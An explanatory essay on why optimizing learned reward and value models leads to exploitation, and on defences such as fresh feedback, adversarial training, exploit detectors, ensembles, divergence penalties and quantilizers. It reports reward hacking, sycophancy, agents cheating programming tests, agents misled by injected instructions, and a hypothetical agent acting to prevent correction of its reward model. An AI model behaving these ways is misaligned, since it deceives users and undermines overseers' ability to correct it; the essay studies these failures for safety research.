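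Without special training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size. In a second, more modern family, larger models resisted attack somewhat better on the harmlessness task but not obviously better on the helpfulness task.

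Training on attacked examples worked much more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of that pool and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Large models that started out more robust kept their advantage but did not extend it.

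The protection also carried over to other attacks better in larger models. After training on attacks at the end of a text, the larger models resisted most attacks placed 90% of the way through, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute the attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more on training. The relation was roughly

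attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

with s below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's cost by only about 41%. An attacker who also doubled its compute would come out ahead. So for a model of fixed size, attack gains more than defence from extra compute.

Larger models shifted the balance between attack and defence in the defender's favour. If the shift continued, attacking a big enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers much smaller than today's leading models, with one kind of defence. Less compute-intensive ways of finding attacks for training might also help the defender.

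Developers often scale up a policy and its value model together, so a more robust value model is safer to optimize only if its robustness grows faster than the optimization pressure from the policy's training. If a larger value model takes ten times as much pressure to exploit, but the policy's training applies ten times as much, the model is no safer to optimize.

### Recent models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show a weak relation between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, which it describes as ten times larger and better on capability tests, but their resistance to attack did not differ in proportion. Its evidence on whether more computation during use improves robustness was inconclusive. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested models from one family with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the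 larger ones took more effort to attack but were not correspondingly more robust.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, code and web pages. Every agent was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly correlated with robustness. Participants chose which agents and scenarios to attack, so the rates are not a controlled comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference between leading models.

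More recent models seem to fit the pattern. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, office and software tasks in which some information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. On average, scores fell by 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on the other. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the rest, but the overall trend was not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index lost 4% and 47% on the same tasks. The study used ordinary noise and no attacker, so an adversarial search could probably cause larger losses.

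All four studies tested systems that answer questions or carry out tasks rather than score outcomes. There is less evidence on value models, but it is similar. The general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers but differed widely in how often they accepted empty replies.

### From a Go opponent to an optimizing agent

The Go attacker was a separate agent rewarded for making KataGo lose, so it gained most from positions that KataGo overestimated. An agent that pursues a value model's score gains equally from a real improvement and an overestimate of the same size. The Go attacker is therefore more like the one that Bukharin and colleagues trained to exploit reward models, which found severe errors far more often than an ordinary policy did. The Go results are good evidence that a highly capable value model can still have serious errors,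 but they give little indication of how often an agent would find them just by seeking high scores.

Optimizing a learned value model seems to have worked for KataGo, which became superhuman by searching for whatever its value model rates highly. But KataGo has two advantages that an AI pursuing a model of human values would lack. First, every training game ends in a result fixed by the rules, so training corrects the value model on any position the games reach. Second, the search can play forward under the same rules until the danger becomes visible, which is probably why extra visits reduced the attacker's success. An AI that searches over plans with a model of human values gets only more scores from the same model when it looks further ahead. If the model also misjudges the final outcome, deeper search cannot reveal the mistake.

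Even with these advantages, self-play did not remove KataGo's ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. A value model and a policy built from the same language model could also share blind spots. In Go, a shared blind spot stays hidden until an outsider exploits it, but a policy trained on the value model's score can exploit an error without understanding it, because training will reinforce any answer that happens to trigger the error.

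## Training value models to resist exploitation

In most overoptimization experiments, researchers train a reward model once, freeze it and then optimize against it. Developers can instead keep retraining the model on the policy's current outputs, attack it before they rely on it, or train several models and distrust scores where the models disagree. They can also help the people who supply the judgements make better ones.

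### Fresh feedback on the current policy

The simplest fix is to keep collecting human comparisons as the policy trains. People compare outputs from the latest policy, and developers add the comparisons to the training data, update the reward model, and resume training the policy. If the policy has found a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, examples of it appear in the next batch and people mark them down.

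In 2023 the alignment researchers Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Ryan Greenblatt argued online about how much this achieves. Greenblatt held that RLHF with fresh feedback does not need an adversarially robust reward model, because the model only has to capture people's preferences among the answers the current policy gives. A strong enough search could always find errors in the reward model, but each batch of feedback permits a little more optimization, and the next batch can arrive before the policy has changed much.

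On this view, poor robustness only means that people must supply more comparisons. If the policy must move ten times as far as one version of the reward model can safely take it, training takes about ten rounds of feedback, or about twenty if the model is half as robust. Greenblatt thought developers could afford this, because RLHF was already commercially popular and larger models seemed to need fewer comparisons. The people giving feedback would still have to be hard to fool, but he treated that as a separate problem.

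Gleave agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he thought the number needed might grow exponentially. Suppose that 20 superficial features of an answer, such as its length or its use of headings, can each mislead the reward model. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the model to ignore one feature, but about a million are needed if each one fixes only the exact combination of features that people saw. Gleave pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the accidental kind in RLHF would do better.

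He also doubted that human feedback would keep up with training. RLHF in 2023 mostly brought out abilities that a language model had already learned from its training text. Teaching a system to do something better than any human would take far more reinforcement learning, and collecting human comparisons at every stage would cost too much. Developers would then rely on the reward model for longer between updates, and the policy would exploit it.

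Greenblatt suggested that newer methods, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, might avoid the issue. Gleave suspected they would only hide it. Experiments in 2024 found the same overoptimization curve in those methods, which suggests he was right.

Gleave worried mainly that giving a policy a high score for something bad, even briefly, might strengthen a part of it that works against its developers. When people later mark the behaviour down, training might remove that part or teach it to hide better. Greenblatt doubted that occasional rewards for exploits would have much effect on how a policy generalizes. He expected such failures to be harmless and to appear early enough that companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

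To avoid ever rewarding the wrong behaviour, Gleave proposed a roll-back scheme:

1. Save a copy of the policy and train it against the current reward model.
2. Collect human feedback on what the trained policy does.
3. Update the reward model, discard the trained policy and return to the saved copy.
4. Repeat until people approve of the result, and only then move on.

The scheme would probably need many more comparisons than ordinary RLHF. Gleave suggested measuring how many more, to estimate how much poor robustness reduces training efficiency.

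*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives some evidence for both Greenblatt's view and Gleave's. In a simulated benchmark, retraining the reward model each round brought it closer to the true preferences, and overoptimization tended to decrease, as Greenblatt would expect, though the gains diminished from round to round. Restarting each round from the original policy worked reliably but limited how far the policy could be optimized. Policies initialized in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This supports Gleave's claim that the effects of a bad reward can persist, although a policy that keeps behaving badly is much less worrying than one that has learned to hide its bad behavior.

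Gleave later accepted that in plain RLHF the problem is mostly that developers need more feedback. At worst, he thought, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. He still expected trouble on tasks too complex for people to judge, because people would not notice the mistakes they needed to correct.

### Plans that are carried out before anyone can object

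Both men mostly discussed cases where no single mistake is disastrous, an assumption Greenblatt stated explicitly. The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner considered an agent that can plan. He assumed that people's judgements are perfect but expensive, that developers update the reward model throughout training, and that the agent actually pursues a high score.

An agent of this kind can use its world model to form a plan without trying it first. If the plan exploits an error in the reward model, people see the result only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the damage is permanent. The agent may also predict that people will correct the reward model. Because the current model would score the results of a correction as worse, the agent has a reason to prevent it. Jenner was unsure how hard this would be to fix. He said he would not be shocked if it turned out not to matter in practice,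 but his best guess was that it is a serious problem.

Developers could ask for feedback on plans before the agent carries them out. Christiano's benchmark already does this by having people score the predicted sequences that the search rates highest. This protects against harmful plans only if the agent's predictions show the harm and reviewers recognize it.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers look for a value model's errors before optimizing against it. They build an attacker to find inputs that the model gets wrong, add those inputs to the training data with correct labels, and train the model again.

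Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to use adversarial training for high-stakes reliability. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, discussed it in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The task was to continue pieces of fan fiction without describing anyone getting hurt. A classifier checked each continuation, and people searched for injuries that it missed. Training the classifier on these examples roughly doubled the time people needed to find another, but they still could.

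To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues used answers from their trained attacker instead of from people. They kept only answers that scored above the starting policy's average and on which two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an ordinary answer from the starting policy and labelled the ordinary answer as better. No person checked these labels. This saves labour, but the method relies on the attacker's answers being worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again.

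After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. On real comparison data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. When a gold model was used to measure true value, though, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly, so the repair mostly delayed the decline. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

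Two rounds of training were enough to defeat one kind of attacker, but others might still succeed. In Go, new attackers kept beating KataGo after nine rounds of similar training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training a reward model against one attack protects it from another. They took answers that people had rejected and edited them step by step, keeping the edits that raised the score most. An attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the one people had chosen. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted a success if the score went up.

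The table gives the attacks' success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

| Reward model trained against | Simple edits to letters and words | Word swaps guided by the model's own gradients | Natural-looking swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
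| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated the models' vulnerability to them, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92% of the time. No method gave much protection against natural-looking swaps, which are probably the closest of these attacks to what a policy would write. The attacks could run for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, so the high success rates overstate the danger from a casual attacker. Defended models also took more steps to fool. With the combined training, the average for natural-looking swaps rose from 49 steps to 83. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy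 seen in image classifiers did not appear here.

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies on the defended reward models. An AI judge slightly preferred their answers to those from a policy trained on an undefended model. In one typical comparison, the defended side won 46% of the time, lost 43% and tied the rest. The policies trained on defended models also moved less far from their starting point. A more heavily defended reward model was worse at predicting ordinary comparisons, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected it, but the policies trained on it were about as good.

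### A second model that watches for exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector to work alongside a frozen reward model. A "Hacker" policy learns to earn high scores from the reward model. The detector, called the "Auditor", reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes just before the final score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so the two improve together.

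The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. To separate them, Beigi and colleagues compare two directions in the space of activations: from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred, and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. The suspicion score for a Hacker answer is

suspicion = (1 − alignment of the two directions) × (excess score over the preferred answer)

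where an alignment of 1 means that the directions are the same. Suppose an answer's excess is 1.5. If its alignment is 0.9, its suspicion is only 0.15. If its alignment is 0.2, its suspicion is 1.2, and it probably goes into the Auditor's training data as an exploit.

During ordinary training, the policy's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. That probability is first raised to a power that sets how severe the penalty is. With a power of 1, an answer that scores 4 but has a 10% chance of being genuine gets a reward of 0.4. Multiplying works only for positive scores, because at the same 10% a score of −2 would rise to −0.2. Since the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, developers would have to choose it carefully.

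The table gives results for one 8-billion-parameter language model. Sycophancy is how often the model abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed, and gaming is how often it passed programming tests by cheating.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
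| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adversarial training by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the extra sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, and about 70% of the extra gaming. The method's inventors reported these results themselves, and they checked the Auditor's good examples against known correct answers, which don't exist for open-ended questions about what people value.

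Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during the final training, reasoning that it has already faced a policy trying to deceive it and that ordinary training puts less pressure on it. That is reasonable at the scale they tested, but the Auditor is also a learned model, and a stronger policy could search for answers that fool both it and the reward model. Its definition of an exploit also misses answers that move in the same direction as real improvements, such as a report that looks slightly more thorough than it is.

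### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job, usually on the same comparisons but with different random starting points or data order. The policy can train on the group's average score. A pessimistic version subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score used = average score − λ · (standard deviation of the members' scores)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The reasoning is that the members learned the same training data, so they should agree on familiar answers and disagree on strange ones. An answer that only one member overrates then loses most of its advantage.

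*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization, using a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in the title of their study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Bukharin and colleagues summarize this and similar work as showing that ensembles can slow reward hacking but cannot prevent it.

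The members' errors are partly the same. Write each member's error as a shared part plus an individual part, and suppose a fraction ρ of the error's variance σ² is shared. The average of K members then has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging an ensemble of value models reduces the members' individual errors but not the errors they share. If half the variance is shared, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 23%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 29%. Shared errors come from what the members have in common, such as their training comparisons, the labellers and often the underlying language model. If labellers tended to prefer longer answers, every member learns to prefer them.

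Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they all share, and a pessimistic penalty on disagreement can make matters worse. Suppose three reward models score a flattering but false answer at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and an honest, unusual one at 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 5 and 4. Subtracting one standard deviation (λ = 1) lowers them to 4.92 and 3.18, which widens the false answer's lead from 1 point to about 1.7 and pushes the policy towards it.

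Newer results are consistent with this. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, averaging several reward models left a sycophancy rate of 49.8%, still above the starting policy's 34.1%. Bukharin and colleagues' method, which uses disagreement between two reward models to find attacks, had a similar weakness, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to biases that both models learned from the same data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker will miss answers that every model overrates. Among ordinary answers, disagreement is almost unrelated to quality, so penalizing it may only add noise. Ensembles are more useful for detecting very strange inputs than for correcting scores in general.

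### Evaluators with AI help

All these methods train the value model to match somebody's judgement. Write h(x) for the evaluator's judgement of a plan x, with r(x) and v(x) for the proxy score and true value as before. Then

r(x) − v(x) = [r(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − v(x)]

The first bracket is the value model's error in predicting the evaluator, and the second is the evaluator's own error. Fresh feedback, adversarial training and ensembles can all shrink the first bracket, but they don't affect the second. Suppose a consultant's honest report is worth 3 and people rate it 3, while a polished but misleading one is worth 1 and people rate it 4. More comparisons would only make the reward model's prediction of 4 for the misleading report more confident. Even if the first bracket were zero, the agent's search would favour whatever people overrate most.

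An evaluator who can be fooled therefore limits what any of these methods can achieve. A person or language model checking the outputs an attacker finds cannot label an exploit as bad if the exploit fools the checker too. Llama 3 405B, for example, failed to recognize most of the attacks on one Nemotron reward model.

The natural response is to help people judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* calls both approaches plausible for mildly superhuman systems and notes that they build directly on RLHF, since they also learn a reward from an expensive overseer.

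In Christiano's simplified account of such a scheme, developers randomly sample an AI's decisions and have supervisor AIs help evaluate them. The scheme works if any action the AI knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward. The AI then does best by choosing good actions, even though people check only a few of them. The scheme fails if the AI finds an action that it knows is bad but expects the supervisors to approve.

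Assistance moves the limit, but the assistants are also models that can be exploited. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that assistants can guard against attempts to trick the person, but not against inputs that deceive the person and the assistants at once. Fresh feedback also becomes less effective as a repair. In plain RLHF, a person can usually see that an odd answer is bad, but on a task she can judge only with an assistant, she may have no independent way to notice that the assistant is wrong.

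Gleave suggested the easier target of training a model to imitate human judgement where that judgement is reliable and to answer "I don't know" everywhere else, including on adversarial inputs. The cases it declines to judge could then go to assisted evaluation. Detecting adversarial inputs is still an unsolved problem, but it may be easier than scoring them correctly.

### Situations with no feedback yet

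Ambitious value learning asks more of these methods than RLHF does, because the agent has to cope with situations that nobody has met.

Fresh feedback is the best supported of the four methods for today's language models, but it is the least suited to training a value model to resist exploitation. It corrects the value model after the policy has produced something new, so it relies on mistakes being visible and reversible. An agent could keep its mistakes visible and reversible by acting slowly and asking for feedback often, but it would then be closer to a narrow value learner.

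Adversarial training is the most promising method in principle because it can supply unfamiliar inputs before the agent meets them, but it has two requirements that are hard to meet here. First, the attacker has to find the errors that the finished agent would find, since the protection Tamber and colleagues measured often did not carry over even between different ways of editing the same answer. Second, somebody has to label each input, and people may disagree about the right label for a future involving new technologies or new kinds of minds, or have no view at all.

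Ensembles can respond to a new situation without a label, because they only have to detect that it is new. Jenner acknowledged that recognizing something as strange is easier than valuing it, but worried that penalizing strangeness changes the agent's goal. An agent that loses points whenever the world looks unlike its training data has a reason to keep the world from changing, even when people would welcome the change. For an AI with ambitious goals, nearly every worthwhile plan would eventually trigger the penalty. Using disagreement within the ensemble as a signal to stop and ask a person avoids this problem, provided that the person is available and able to judge.

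Assisted evaluation is the only one of the four that could improve the judgements themselves. If it worked, people could assess detailed predictions of unfamiliar futures, and adversarial training could use their assessments as labels. Its success is hardest to verify in those cases, because the outcomes that would show whether a judgement about the distant future was right come long after the agent has acted on it.

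## Limiting how hard an agent searches

A value model that is too fragile for a strong search may be good enough for a weak one, so developers can weaken the search as well as improve the model. Weakening the search does not require finding the model's errors first, but it also means the agent finds fewer good plans.

### The KL penalty

RLHF already limits the search by penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the objective for an agent that takes many steps. In words, it is

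objective = average proxy score − λ · average KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities

Both averages are over the situations the new policy encounters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did earlier. For a chatbot, a whole answer counts as one action.

The penalty depends on an average, so a rare outcome can become far more common at a small cost. If the old policy causes a disaster with probability p and the new one with probability P, the KL divergence need only be

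P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

If p is one in a million, a divergence of 1 nat allows P to reach about 9.5%, and 0.1 nats allows about 1.2%. Training will raise P this far only if the value model greatly overrates the disaster. If all other outcomes score the same, the best penalized policy reaches 9.5% when the disaster scores about 11.6β higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, an overestimate of about 1.2 points is enough.

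A policy could make an already common error much more often while staying close to where it started. Luo and colleagues' robot, for example, opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before any training.

The penalty is also weak when small changes add up. Suppose an agent gives a patient either a high or a low dose of a drug, and the old policy chooses each half the time. Choosing the low dose 55% of the time adds only 0.005 nats to the penalty per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the new policy will typically give about 550 low doses, and the old policy would give that many or more in fewer than one in a thousand runs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum gain in true value.

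### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If the new policy reaches some situation 1,000 times as often as the old one, that ratio enters KL divergence as log 1,000, or 6.9, and χ² divergence as roughly 1,000.

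Their guarantee assumes only that proxy score and true value have a positive correlation r in the situations the old policy visits. Put both on a scale where the old policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is then

proxy score = r · true value + √(1 − r²) · noise

where the noise is uncorrelated with true value and also has a standard deviation of 1. Moving to a new policy can shift the average of any such quantity by at most √χ². The noise can therefore explain only part of a rise in the proxy score, and the rest must come from true value:

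gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy score − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

For the best of 10 plans in the earlier example with normal errors, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.69, compared with 0.76 from the sharper bound published in 2026. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the old one. But there may be no policy that makes it positive, and the bound is useless if the new policy enters situations that the old one never reached.

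Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, in a small grid world, and on a language model. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. For the language model, a large reward model stood in for true value and a small one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the rows use different scales.

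| Task | Old policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

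Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. The KL penalty on actions prevented the large losses, but it gained almost nothing in the epidemic task and left the policy slightly worse than the old one in the blood sugar task, where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the old one in its actions, but its patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on situations improved on the old policy in every task, though in the epidemic task it captured only about a ninth of the gain available from training on the true reward.

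These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers chose the best strength for each by looking at true reward, which a real developer could not do. The recommended strength can be calculated from the theory, but only if r is known. The method also needs a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's situations from the old one's, and a strong policy might exploit that network's mistakes too.

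For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations, so the language model's small gain came only from replacing KL with χ². Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ for language models trained over long conversations or with tools. They did not train a language model on the true reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit the large reward model too.

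### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct limit. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q. It imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, becomes a maximizer that chooses the highest-scoring action possible under that distribution.

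Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which the guarantee rests. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what remains so that the probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

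Now give every action a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the trusted distribution

If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in ten thousand. A KL penalty is much looser. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is about 4.6 nats, and a policy limited only by that divergence could cause the same disaster 38% of the time.

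The bound does not depend on the value model, so it holds even if an adversary designed the model. The agent needs a robust value model only to perform well, because it relies on the trusted distribution to avoid doing great harm.

No rule with the same protection achieves a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Someone who doesn't know where the hidden harms lie must assume that they could all fall on one action, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Within that limit, the average score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get the full increase, as they do in a quantilizer. Best-of-100 sampling also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.67 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

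A developer with a good generator can build a quantilizer by sampling, for example by drawing 10,000 answers from a language model, ranking them, and returning one of the best 100 at random. An answer appears on average 10,000 · D(a) times, and each copy has at most a 1% chance of being returned, so the bound still holds. Drawing a million answers and choosing among the best 10,000 adds no risk, whereas best-of-n sampling becomes riskier as n grows.

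MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, discusses a standard objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to reach its goal. A quantilizer would rarely build one if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution.

### When the guarantee is weak

The bound assumes that hidden effects are costs. Carey extended it to cases where an action can also be better than its proxy score by up to c. If the trusted distribution's hidden effects average at least −k, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

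average proxy score − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

With q = 0.01 and c = 1, the last term alone subtracts 99 points. The trusted distribution may look harmless on average because the hidden benefits of its ordinary actions offset the harm of a few terrible ones, which the quantilizer may select.

If the value model never overrates an action by more than a known amount, maximizing guarantees the highest proxy score minus that amount, and imitation guarantees the trusted distribution's performance. The better of these two guarantees is stronger than quantilizing's. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

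Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, training each one to imitate only the human demonstrations with the best proxy scores. In one game, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

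Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games, and the quantilizers beat it each time. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also much better than plain imitation, but in the other two games quantilizers were somewhat worse. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. One likely reason for the poor results is that a small q leaves few demonstrations to learn from. For example, the top tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38.

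Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. A quantilizer with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster at each decision has about a 10% chance of disaster over 1,000 decisions. The risk can grow much more when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it requires six unusual steps in a row, each with a 10% probability under the trusted distribution, so that the full sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take all six with certainty if the value model ranks them highest.

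If the agent instead quantilizes over whole six-step plans, the chance is at most one in 100,000. But the whole plan then shares one small limit on divergence from the trusted plan. With q = 0.01 and 1,000 decisions, that limit is 4.6 nats, or about 0.005 nats per decision, which is enough to move from 50% to 55% in the dosing example. A long plan can therefore differ only slightly from the trusted one at each step, or substantially at only a few steps.

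A quantilizer's safety also depends on the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if only one apple in a large heap is rotten, picking at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked each apple, but picking as selectively as possible might leave only the rotten one. The essay then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If 1% of the trusted actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no useful guarantee.

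Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for a quantilizer's base distribution, but people's actions are safe partly because of the situations people are in. Someone who suddenly controlled thousands of fast AI systems might do things that look ordinary and have enormous effects. A model trained to imitate people may also mispredict their behaviour in such a situation, where there is little data. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution. Taylor also suggested limiting the agent's effects only within a chosen domain, so that it could still have a large effect elsewhere.

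### Choosing from what a generator proposes

In 2023, participants in an online forum debated whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust. One argued that they do, because an agent's planner is itself the attacker when it searches for high scores.

Another participant replied that this depends on where the plans come from. If a face classifier is easy to fool, searching every possible image for the highest score will probably turn up an adversarial example that looks nothing like a face. But the participant bet that if someone drew 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and kept the five with the highest scores, all five would still be faces, because the generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture. An agent could likewise draw plans from a model trained on what had worked before and choose a good one.

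The opponent accepted the prediction. Choosing one image from 10,000 applies only about 13 bits of selection, since 2^13 is about 8,000. This is safe if it takes more bits than that to make the generator produce an adversarial image. Neither of them knew how many bits it would take, but the opponent agreed that the number might be large enough for the scheme to work in practice.

They disagreed about agents whose generator also learns from the value model. If developers reward the generator for high scores, gradient descent can teach it to produce what the value model overrates. The opponent's example was a value model that overrates blue diamonds. The policy learns to care about blueness, and when it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. The policy will not copy every error in the value model, but the opponent saw no reason to expect the policy's own errors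 to cancel the value model's.

The other side answered that a policy learns only from what it encounters in training. If it never made counterfeit money in training, the value model's rating of counterfeit money never influenced it, so it has no particular reason to make any.

The experiments on language models partly support both sides. Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker found severe errors far more often than an ordinary policy did. But Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to exploit its judge's tendency to overrate empty replies, though no one intended it to. A fixed generator gives only partial protection, since the gold score in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments eventually fell.

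### What a cautious agent gives up

A quantilizer limits the probability of good plans as tightly as that of bad ones. If a brilliant plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability at most one in ten million. It can reliably do what a skilled person manages one time in a hundred, but not what people almost never manage.

This is a serious limitation for ambitious value learning. In a related debate, one participant argued that penalizing distance from ordinary behaviour sacrifices quality for typicality, and that most good futures would look strange today. Faces are an easy case because a face generator is trained on many of them. The participant predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces, however well a classifier guided it.

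The reply was that an AI can gradually learn to do new things by repeatedly retraining its generator on its own plans. That would work, but it gives up the protection that comes from limiting the search. If each round makes the best tenth of plans ten times as likely, a one-in-a-million plan could become typical after six rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found a similar trade-off when policies returned to their starting point before each round of training.

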